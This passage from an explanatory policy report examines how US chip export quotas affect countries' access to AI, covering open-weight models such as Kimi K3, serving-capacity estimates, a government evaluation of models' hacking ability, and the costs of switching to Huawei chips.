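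The EU has the most ambitious shared programme, which aims to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. All five together would have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American site with about 550,000. The EU will also import the chips. Pooling can give small countries access to a large cluster, but it doesn't reduce their dependence on the supplier.

### Models that anyone can download

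The easiest way round a chip limit is to use a model that someone else has trained. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download, copy and run the model. A quota on chips can't stop this, because the weights are only a file.

Running the model still requires chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them would require 18 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Any of the quotas in the 2025 framework would have allowed that many.

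A quota does limit how many people the model can serve at once. As before, the table below assumes a model that performs 80 billion operations per token on chips running at a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed. It also assumes that each user or agent receives 50 tokens a second while active, and that people spread their use evenly over the day.

| Limit in the 2025 framework | H100s | AI agents working nonstop | People using it 15 minutes a day |
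|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one company, one year | 1,700 | 84,000 | 8 million |
| Basic national cap | 50,000 | 2.5 million | 240 million |
| National validated end user, end of 2027 | 320,000 | 16 million | 1.5 billion |

Under these assumptions, the basic cap would be more than enough to give each of Malaysia's about 35 million people a chatbot, but far too small for every worker to have several agents running all day. Chip quotas therefore restrict a country more as its companies move from asking chatbots questions to giving agents work.

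Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes getting an AI model from being able to use it. In one version of his model, a user gains a capability when it finds an adequate substitute or becomes able to use the published weights, whichever comes first. If a Kenyan hospital would need 18 months to get its own servers but could rent a comparable service in six, the real delay is six months. A chip quota lengthens this delay only if it delays both routes.

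The most detailed public comparison of Chinese models with others is a joint evaluation of hacking ability by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes in July 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of 41 recent software flaws, while the previous best open-weight model scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, which the best closed models did on about 20 of the flaws.

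The institutes also tested the models on a simulated company network with 32 steps to a full break-in. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

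A model's hacking ability is a poor guide to how well it can summarise medical notes or answer citizens' questions. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that a country's fallback may now be a capable general-purpose system. Both Moonshot and the American companies have released stronger models since July. So CSIS was largely right in early 2025 when it expected China to attract countries with good, cheap open models, even though China couldn't offer them enough chips.

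Relying on open models has weaknesses too. Chinese developers need chips to train the next model, and Moonshot depends partly on renting Nvidia chips abroad. If the November 2026 rule slows Moonshot down, governments that rely on its free models will also wait longer for better ones. Beijing could restrict publication, and in July the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, which nobody can recall, and the computers to run them.

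Countries can also improve an open model or train a smaller one. Woodward and Rogoyski say that adapting an existing model to a national language costs less than $10 million. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms halve, about every eight months, the computing power needed for a given level of performance. If that continued for three years, a country could get about 23 times as much training from the same chips. The leading developers would benefit from the same advances, so a capped country could do much more than before without catching up.

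### What would keep buyers on American chips

CSIS set out three conditions for the 2025 framework to last. Complying with it had to cost less than switching, other suppliers' chips had to remain too inefficient to be a serious alternative, and China's AI industry had to develop more slowly than Washington expected. For a single buyer, the choice comes down to whether

price + compliance + delay < rival's price + extra running costs + cost of switching

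for the same amount of computing power.

A data centre that would draw 10 megawatts with Nvidia B200s would need about 23 megawatts to do the same work with Ascend 910Cs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $11 million a year. If the owner has borrowed $250 million at 8%, a six-month wait for a licence costs $10 million in interest. The 910C's inefficiency alone therefore probably wouldn't keep an owner waiting for American chips through repeated delays, and an owner whose application fails can't buy them at all.

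At the moment, the shortage of Huawei chips does more to keep these buyers on American ones, because Huawei couldn't supply most of them even if they wanted to switch. That shortage depends on export controls on chipmaking machines and memory, which need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If Washington loses their cooperation, Huawei could have enough chips to sell to Malaysia and Thailand, however many American chips those countries are allowed to buy.

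Washington has also tried to make switching to Chinese chips riskier. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the Ascend 910C anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. By September 2026 no government had openly defied the warning. If Malaysia installs 910Cs in its Chinese system and the United States doesn't respond, other governments will have much less reason to take the warning seriously.
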